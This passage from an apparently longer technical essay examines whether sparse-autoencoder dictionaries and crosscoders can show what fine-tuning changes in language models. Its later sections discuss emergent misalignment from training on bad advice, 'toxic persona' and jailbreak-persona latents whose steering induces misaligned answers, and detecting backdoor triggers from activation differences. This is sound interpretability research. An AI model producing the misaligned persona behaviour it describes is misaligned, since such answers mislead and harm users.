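To test it, they ran the base and chat versions of their six models on the same 10 million tokens of web text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13.0% of tokens in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle and 12.7% in the late layers (medians across the models). They then calculated two measures on these tokens. The Explained Ratio compares the dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

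$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}\left(x_{\text{chat}},\, \mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\right)}{\mathrm{MSE}\left(x_{\text{chat}},\, x_{\text{base}}\right)} .$$

A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The Intersection Ratio compares the sets of active latents, $f_{\text{base}}$ and $f_{\text{chat}}$:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|} .$$

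The Explained Ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and the Intersection Ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents per token, the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning must have reassigned existing latents, because the overlap is low even though the dictionary still reconstructs the chat activations well.

The Explained Ratio is an easy test to pass on these tokens. If two activations have a cosine similarity $c$ between 0 and 0.9, then whatever their lengths,

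$$\|x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\|^2 \;\ge\; (1 - c^2)\,\|x_{\text{chat}}\|^2 \;>\; 0.19\,\|x_{\text{chat}}\|^2 .$$

Any dictionary whose squared error is below 19% of the activation's squared length will score under 1, so the result shows little more than that the dictionary reconstructs chat activations fairly well. It also doesn't rule out new directions, because a ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 means that the remaining squared error is 30–70% as large as the squared difference between the models. Some of that error would exist without fine-tuning. Measuring the dictionary's error on the base activations for the same tokens would show how much.

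The Intersection Ratio is harder to interpret because replacing a latent with a near-duplicate affects it as much as replacing the latent with an unrelated one.

### Would noise have the same effect?

Small perturbations can also change which latents a TopK dictionary selects. In the two-dimensional dictionary from the first section, which keeps only one latent, the activation $(2, 0.99)$ gives the first latent a value of 2 and the third a value of 1.992, so the first is active. Moving the activation to $(2, 1.01)$ raises the third latent's value to 2.008, so the third becomes active instead. The two activations have a cosine similarity above 0.9999, and the dictionary misses 19.7% of the squared length of each, but the Intersection Ratio is 0.

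Galichin and colleagues report no noise baseline, so it's unclear how much of the low overlap comes from this kind of switching. The closest measurements are in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025). In an ordinary TopK dictionary, the weakest active latent was typically only 0.0001 ahead of the strongest inactive one. Baker and Li also trained dictionaries that add random noise to each latent's value before selecting the largest. When such a dictionary processed the same token twice, the overlap between the two sets of active latents was 0.075 to 0.29 on the same measure, depending on the amount of noise, compared with 0.067 for random selection.

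These figures are in the same range as Galichin and colleagues', but the settings differ a lot. Baker and Li used a one-layer model and kept 256 of 2,048 latents, so far more latents were close to the cutoff than when a dictionary keeps 100 of 65,536. They also added independent noise to every latent, whereas fine-tuning changes the activation itself. Their noise reduced the variance explained by the reconstruction from 90% to 75% or less. Dictionaries with learned thresholds (JumpReLU) were much more stable, with an overlap of about 0.71 once the noise was small enough for them to hold their target L0.

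A rough calculation suggests what random noise would do in Gemma 2 2B. To lower an activation's cosine similarity to 0.9, the noise must be about 48% as long as the activation. Spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions, it would shift the activation along any one latent's direction by about

$$\frac{0.48}{\sqrt{2304}} = 1\%$$

of the activation's length. If 100 latents contributed equally in unrelated directions, each would account for about 10% of that length. Noise would therefore change a typical active latent by only a tenth of its value, so the strong ones should survive. The weakest could still lose their places, because more than 65,000 inactive latents compete for them. Random noise alone probably wouldn't bring the overlap down to 0.1, but it might explain some of the higher values.

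One could measure this by adding random vectors of the right length to the base activations and recalculating the Intersection Ratio. In a related experiment, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* moved a model's original activations along the main directions in which fine-tuning had shifted them and recorded which latents switched on or off. Latents with no obvious connection to the task switched consistently across different kinds of fine-tuning. This could be a side effect of training, or those latents might be close to their thresholds. Moving the activations the same distance in random directions would help distinguish these explanations.

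Changing the surrounding text would give another useful baseline. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) kept the model fixed and changed the prompt around an unchanged phrase, for example by putting an unrelated sentence or the word "Prompt:" in front of it. They measured the latents at the phrase's last token. Across 27 dictionaries and eight models, they found changes in activity that recurred in the same direction from one prompt variant to another. In all 27 dictionaries, added context and wrappers had a larger effect than small edits such as extra punctuation. If an irrelevant sentence lowers the overlap in the base model about as much as fine-tuning does, a low Intersection Ratio isn't good evidence that latents have taken on new roles.

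### Which latents represent refusal?

Galichin and colleagues also looked for drift in one behavior, refusal in Gemma 2 2B. As in the November 2024 study, they ranked latents by how much more active the latents were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, then fitted a weighted sum of the top ones to the chat model's refusal direction. Here they worked at layer 15 and allowed no negative weights. Unlike the earlier study, they ranked the base dictionary's latents twice, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's.

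| Number of latents | Cosine similarity, chosen from chat activations | Cosine similarity, chosen from base activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 of the top 64 latents appear in both rankings. When the researchers intervened on the chat model, the direction rebuilt from the chat ranking influenced whether the model refused, but the one rebuilt from the base ranking had much less effect. They conclude that fine-tuning produced refusal by giving existing latents a new role.

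Both similarities are well above chance, since 64 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would reach a similarity of at most about $\sqrt{64/2304} \approx 0.17$. But a cosine of 0.51 accounts for only $0.51^2 = 26\%$ of the refusal direction's squared length. Other latents in the dictionary might explain the rest, or part of it might be new.

The low overlap is weaker evidence than it appears because the prompts also differed. Galichin and colleagues measured the chat model's activations at the last token of the chat template and the base model's at the line break after the instruction, since the base model has no template. Mei and Ma's results suggest that changing the prompt format can alter which latents respond even when the model stays the same. Running the chat model on the plain format, or the base model on the chat template, would separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the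 prompt format.

The chat ranking also comes from the same model and token position as the refusal direction, so it would probably reconstruct that direction better even if fine-tuning had changed little. The intervention shows that base-dictionary latents can capture something the chat model uses to refuse. Showing that they had another role before fine-tuning would also require knowing what text activates them in the base model, which the study doesn't report.

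### Persona latents in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* has the clearest example of base latents that remain informative after fine-tuning. To find out why training on insecure code or bad advice makes GPT-4o misbehave more broadly, the OpenAI researchers applied their base-model dictionary to the model before and after such training:

1. They averaged each latent's activation over 44 prompts that tend to bring out the bad behavior, and ranked the latents by how much they had increased.
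2. They strengthened each of the top 1,000 latents in the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and weakened the most promising ones in the misaligned models.
3. They interpreted the ten latents with the strongest effects by reading the web documents and conversations that activated them most.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent. In web documents, it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and in conversations, to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by assigning it a persona. Strengthening it makes GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and weakening it suppresses the behavior in misaligned models. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

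This latent's effect in a model that has been through chat training and then further fine-tuning therefore fits what it responds to in ordinary web text. This match is much better evidence of preserved meaning than a reconstruction score. But the researchers selected these ten latents from 2.1 million for their strong effects, so they may not be typical.

The increase in the toxic persona latent's activation also perfectly separated the aligned and misaligned models across the advice and code datasets. The activation rose substantially even when only 5% of the training data was bad and the models still scored 0% on the misalignment evaluation. Misaligned answers appeared only when at least 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad.

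The latent doesn't detect every kind of misbehavior, though. It was not very active in some models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though they gave answers that the evaluation counted as misaligned, along with many incoherent ones. The researchers think these models misbehave for a different reason. They also caution that their fine-tuning was brief, so the representations probably stayed similar, and that longer training may require a crosscoder.

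OpenAI's follow-up found that the latent whose activity decreased most was the explanatory-text latent that marks the start of the assistant's replies. Strengthening it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherence also below 1%. Bad-advice training therefore seems to suppress the ordinary assistant persona as well as amplify harmful ones.

### Follow-ups on open models

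In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) found similar latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using dictionaries trained on the chat models. When they repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, 145 of the 200 latents that increased most in Llama were the same each time, as were 158 of 200 in Qwen. The changes therefore aren't mostly random variation between training runs.

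An increase in a harmful-sounding latent's activation doesn't mean the model has become harmful. Arditi and Chen found that many of these latents also became more active after training on good medical advice, though less so than after bad advice. They suggest, with very low confidence, that chat training strongly suppresses these latents and any further fine-tuning partly undoes that suppression.

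*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by comparing models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice in the same field. It used Llama, Qwen and two Gemma models, with dictionaries of 131,000 to 262,000 latents. Training on bad advice amplified latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and suppressed latents for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Most of the 200 latents with the largest changes in each direction had no apparent connection with alignment and tracked things like prompt structure or particular tokens.

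Vetter and colleagues measured how much each latent changed on 44 prompts, and only 7–27% changed at all. This doesn't show that the others kept their meaning, because a latent that is inactive on all 44 prompts in both models has a change of zero.

Their steering experiments are more informative about meaning. In each model, they strengthened about 30 latents whose descriptions suggested a link with misalignment and, for comparison, 50 random latents from the same group of 200. In three of the models, strengthening the chosen latents produced misaligned answers 2.2–4.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.06–0.20% for the random ones. Among the candidates, how much a latent had changed didn't predict its effect. A latent's description was therefore a better guide to its effect than the size of its change.

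The averages are low because about 80% of the chosen latents did not induce misalignment, so a latent with a plausible description may have no effect. A jailbreak-persona latent in Gemma 3 27B had the strongest effect, producing misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than any of the fine-tuned models did. But in Qwen and Gemma 2 9B, weakening the latent that induced the most misalignment did not consistently realign the misaligned models across medical, legal and security advice.

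## Does good reconstruction show that fine-tuning changed little?

Good reconstruction shows that a base dictionary still covers most of the variance in the fine-tuned model's activations, but the model's behavior may have changed a great deal all the same. The argument from a good transfer score to a small change has several steps:

1. The base dictionary reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations almost as well as the base model's.
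2. It can do so only if the fine-tuned model builds its activations from the directions in the dictionary.
3. Those directions are the concepts that the base model uses.
4. The fine-tuned model therefore uses the same concepts, so fine-tuning changed little.

The measurements support the premise that reconstruction is good for most model pairs, at least at middle layers. The claims that link reconstruction to concepts are much less secure. Even if they were true, it wouldn't follow that fine-tuning changed little, because a model can keep all its concepts and use them on different occasions. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, fine-tuning could move an activation from $(5, 0)$ to $(3, 4)$. The dictionary reconstructs both points exactly, even though the activation moved by 89% of its length.

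A good reconstruction score has at least three possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have barely changed the activations. It may have changed them a lot, but in ways that the base dictionary's directions can still represent, as the feature-drift hypothesis holds. Or it may have moved them partly in new directions that the test is too coarse to detect. Only the first explanation justifies saying that fine-tuning "changed little", and only for the layer and kind of text tested.

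### How far did the activations move?

Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on mathematics seems to have barely changed its activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports an average cosine similarity of $c = 0.965$ between the base and fine-tuned activations, which puts the squared difference, $2(1-c)$, at about 7% of the squared length. The base dictionary left 32% of the variance unexplained even on the base model, so it could apparently fail to capture any of a change this size.

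But the two percentages have different denominators. Squared length measures distance from zero, and variance measures distance from the average activation. If the average activation accounts for a share $m$ of the mean squared length, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2 = (1 - m)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2,$$

so a change of 7% of the squared length is $7\%/(1-m)$ of the variance:

| Average activation's share of squared length ($m$) | Change as a share of the variance |
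|---|---|
| 0% | 7% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 35% |

The change is smaller than the dictionary's existing error unless $m$ is above about 78%.

The value of $m$ also affects what the transfer result means. On the fine-tuned model, the unexplained variance rose from 32% to 42%. Suppose the dictionary captured none of the change and produced the same reconstruction as before. If the change is unrelated to the old error, the two add up. The unexplained variance would then rise by 10 points if $m$ were 30%, which matches the measured rise, and by 35 points if $m$ were 80%. In the second case, a rise of only 10 points would mean that the dictionary had captured most of the change. The study doesn't report $m$, so its results are consistent both with a dictionary that captured most of the change and with one that captured none of it.

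The splice loss rose only from 0.15 to 0.16, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning changed little. As in the tests on chat models, a reconstruction that left out the effects of fine-tuning could have kept the loss low by making the model behave more like the base model.

A more direct measure would compare the movement of the reconstruction with the movement of the activation. If $x$ and $x'$ are the base and fine-tuned activations on the same token, then

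$$\text{explained change} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|(x' - x) - (\hat{x}' - \hat{x})\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x' - x\|^2}.$$

This measure is 1 if the reconstruction moves exactly as the activation does, and 0 if the reconstruction does not move. It can be negative if small movements make the dictionary swap one set of latents for another. The published results of the transfer tests described so far don't include this measure, although it only requires running both models on the same text.

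In some models, base dictionaries reconstruct chat activations fairly well even on tokens where the base and chat activations differ substantially, so transfer can't always depend on the activations staying the same.

### What can random directions reconstruct?

If a dictionary of arbitrary directions could reconstruct activations well, a good reconstruction score would be weak evidence of shared concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of 73,728 latents with some parts held at or near random values. The results below are for BatchTopK dictionaries, which keep the largest latent values across a whole batch of tokens. The number kept can vary from token to token and averaged 160 here.

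| Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| decoder directions kept near random starting points | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| decoder directions random, drawn to match the activations' covariance | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| decoder directions random, drawn uniformly | 43.0% | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| encoder random | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

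Probing accuracy measures how well a single latent predicts a property such as a text's sentiment. The editing score measures whether swapping latent values can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. The latents kept near their random starting points were also about as easy to interpret as fully trained ones. Given short descriptions of the latents, a language model predicted where they would be active with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the fully trained dictionary.

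"Near" here means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the random starting direction. In 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any starting direction is that close to a given concept is below 1 in $10^{315}$, so no latent could match the concept exactly. The dictionary still explained 78.5% of the variance.

Even so, this restriction leaves latents considerable room to learn. A latent with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have 36% of its squared length in other directions, so it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to the starting direction. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, explained variance fell to 69.1%. With random directions, the dictionary left about three to four times as much variance unexplained as the fully trained one. Explained variance also distinguished the trained dictionaries more reliably than the other measures did.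 It was significantly higher for trained dictionaries in all 30 comparisons across layers and models, compared with 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

So learned directions improve reconstruction, but a dictionary can score fairly well without directions that match the model's concepts. Rare concepts are especially easy to miss. In the researchers' artificial data, where some directions were much more common than others, even the best type of dictionary found only 43% of the directions.

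Korznikov and colleagues did not test transfer. They trained the unrestricted parts of each dictionary on the model they tested, whereas a transferred dictionary gets no training on the new model. A useful control would be to train a dictionary with random directions on a base model, then apply it unchanged to the chat version. If its score fell no more than a normal dictionary's, successful transfer might only mean that the two models' activations have similar overall statistics. Matching the covariance alone raised explained variance from 43% to 57%, so these statistics could explain much of a transfer score.

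There seems to be no published reply to the study. Its researchers say they are criticizing how people evaluate dictionaries, not dictionaries themselves. Two other papers raise similar concerns. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* finds that dictionaries often get similar reconstruction and interpretability scores on language models with random weights, which have learned no concepts. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged even though dictionaries trained from different random starts are hardly more alike than random dictionaries.

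### How crosscoders look for new concepts

Another approach is to look for new concepts directly. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. For each token, its encoder takes both activations and produces a single set of latent values $f_j$. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each model:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{base}} = b_{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} = b_{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

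If a concept exists only in the chat model, its latent's base direction has nothing to reconstruct and should shrink toward zero. Researchers therefore look for latents with a long chat direction and a very short base one. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. They trained a crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions, using equal amounts of web text and conversations. Of its 73,728 latents, 3,176 met this definition.

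Most of these turned out to be false alarms, which Minder and colleagues trace to the sparsity penalty. The standard crosscoder adds this term to its reconstruction error:

$$\mu \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

The penalty can remove a base direction that the base model uses. As in an ordinary dictionary, it shrinks each reconstructed strength, by 1/2 if the penalty weight is 1. If a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 1/2 in the base model, the crosscoder then reconstructs it at strength 1/2 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so the concept looks chat-only. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

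The penalty also doesn't favor keeping a shared concept in one latent. Suppose a latent has value $\alpha$ and a direction of length 1 in each model, so its penalty is proportional to $\alpha(1 + 1) = 2\alpha$. Two latents, one with only a base direction and one with only a chat direction, produce the same reconstructions with a penalty proportional to $\alpha(1 + 0) + \alpha(0 + 1) = 2\alpha$. The crosscoder may therefore split a shared concept into two latents that each appear exclusive to one model, a problem the researchers call latent decoupling.

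To detect both problems, they measure how much of each latent is present in each model's activations, regardless of the base direction the crosscoder learned. For latent $j$, they find the multiple of its chat contribution that best fits the base activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \left\|\beta f_j(t)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}(t)\right\|^2 .$$

They do the same for the chat activations and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio is near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both models. Of the 3,176 supposedly chat-only latents, 67% had a ratio above 0.6.

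Their correction is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK. This removes the pressure to shorten directions, and splitting a shared concept now uses up two of the limited number of active latents instead of one. The same pattern held in five pairs of models, where "new" means that the latent's direction in the original model is very short:

| Fine-tuned model | "New" latents with the penalty | Of which false | "New" latents with BatchTopK | Of which false |
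|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further trained on medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

The last two rows compare an already fine-tuned model with a version that was trained further. The zeros suggest that the further training mostly reused existing concepts, but crosscoders are also biased toward shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so crosscoder training favors it over a chat-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0. As a result, a crosscoder can easily miss subtle new concepts.

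### What the chat-specific latents do

The 134 remaining latents in Gemma 2 2B are only 0.2% of the dictionary, but many concern behavior central to a chat model. They include latents for harmful requests, requests based on stereotypes, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own experiences. When Minder and colleagues strengthened the harmful-request latent on the prompt "How do I make cheese?", the model first refused, on the grounds that cheesemaking requires specific knowledge and safety precautions, but then gave some general information.

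*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* reports good transfer on web text for this same pair of models. A pair can therefore have a good transfer score even if fine-tuning changed when the model refuses.

Minder and colleagues tested how much the latents matter overall by adding the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation at layer 13 and passing the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. They ranked 3,176 latents by how short the base direction was relative to the chat direction. Near the start of the response, the top half closed 50% of the gap between the models, while the bottom half closed only 6%. Using all the crosscoder's latents closed 78% of the gap near the start, but 59% over whole responses.

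They also added the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct to the base model's reconstruction. Over whole responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the crosscoder's latents did. The crosscoder explained 87–88% of the variance in each model, so the remaining 12–13% contained at least as much of the behavioral difference as the latents did. This is strong evidence that explained variance is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning has changed a model. The problem could well be worse for a base dictionary, which has never been trained on the chat model's activations.

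A "chat-specific" latent may represent a concept that the base model already had. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. In their first crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent with almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different text. The models seem to share these directions but use them differently, and a base dictionary could reconstruct such a change perfectly.

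### Dictionaries trained on the difference

A crosscoder uses most of its latents on what the two models share. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting one model's activations from the other's and training an ordinary dictionary on the result:

$$\Delta = x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\Delta} = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i .$$

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this design with a crosscoder on models that have hidden triggers. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, tried it on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and repeated the experiment of adding reconstructions to the base activations:

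| Dictionary | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by the error |
|---|---|---|
| crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| difference dictionary | 88% | 30% |

The two percentages in a row needn't sum to 100, because the effects on the model's predictions aren't additive. Explained variance would have been misleading here too. The difference dictionary explained 82% of the variance in its input, compared with 91% for an ordinary dictionary trained on the chat model. But when Dumas and colleagues used only the latents most specific to the chat model, the difference dictionary closed about 40–60% of the gap, while the ordinary dictionary and the crosscoder closed 10–20%. The difference dictionary had more such latents, but even a version with only 2,304 latents in total closed 37–55%.

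They also looked for chat-specific latents in a base dictionary by running it on the chat model's activations. The latents that scored as most chat-specific weren't interpretable. By contrast, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found interpretable latents in a base dictionary that controlled the fine-tuned models' behavior. That paper used a much wider dictionary, though, and selected latents by steering the model with them.

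Two other researchers trained a difference dictionary of 18,000 latents on the same layer in a two-week project in 2025. They looked for tokens where the base and chat models made very different predictions, then ranked the latents by how much adding each one would move the base model's prediction toward the chat model's. In one response to an inappropriate request for a translation, the chat model's next word was "you", while the base model gave 99% probability to a quotation mark. Adding one latent's direction to the base model made it predict "you" with 90% probability and halved the divergence between the two models' predictions.

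The choice of word affected what the base model did next. It translated the phrase 92% of the time after the quotation mark and 71% of the time after "you". Other latents controlled role-play and expressions of uncertainty. These results are preliminary, and the researchers didn't check whether a base dictionary had similar latents.

A new direction in a difference dictionary isn't necessarily a new concept. In the two-dimensional example, moving from $(5, 0)$ to $(3, 4)$ gives a difference of $(-2, 4)$. No latent in the base dictionary points that way, and applying the dictionary directly to the difference would miss 20% of its squared length. A difference dictionary would learn a latent for this direction, even though the base dictionary reconstructs both activations perfectly.

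Sometimes the average difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations is enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, without any dictionary. Researchers have found that narrow fine-tuning often leaves a constant shift in the activations, even on unrelated web text. Adding more of this shift while the model generates text can make it write about the subject it was fine-tuned on.

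### If fine-tuning added one small, decisive direction

Suppose fine-tuning adds a direction that the base dictionary can't represent at all and changes nothing else. It is active on one token in 500 and accounts for 2% of the activation's squared length there. On those tokens it determines whether the model refuses, and leaving it out raises the loss by 3 nats. The usual measures would come out roughly as follows, treating squared length as equal to variance:

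| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, all tokens | 0.99998 |
| Cosine similarity, affected tokens only | 0.99 |
| Rise in FVU from missing the direction | 0.00004 |
| Rise in splice loss, all tokens | 0.006 nats |
| Rise in splice loss, affected tokens only | 3 nats |

A reader would notice the change only in the last row, because the activations are nearly identical even on the affected tokens. Comparing with a native dictionary might not help, because a direction this rare may not have its own latent there either, and both dictionaries would then score almost the same. Even without knowing what changed, researchers can find the affected tokens by selecting those where the two models' predictions differ most, as in the two-week project.

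A standard crosscoder could also miss the direction, because it is biased toward shared latents. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this bias by reserving some latents for each model and fixing their directions in the other model at zero. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also reserves latents for what the models don't share, and uses them to represent the difference in activations. On ten models with known, narrow fine-tuning, it found a latent related to the trained behavior in all ten, while ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders did so in five with one sparsity setting and four with another. These misses are also a reason for caution about the zeros that Minder and colleagues found after medical training and reinforcement learning.

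A difference dictionary has the best chance of finding the direction in this example. Everything the models share cancels out, so a direction that accounts for 2% of the chat activation accounts for the whole difference. Real fine-tuning changes many other things at once, which would make the direction harder to isolate, and a direction that is rarely active would still need enough examples in the training text.

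None of these dictionaries can show that the direction is decisive. That requires an intervention, such as the steering step in OpenAI's persona study, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) also describe. In this example, steering candidates taken from a base dictionary would not include the new direction.
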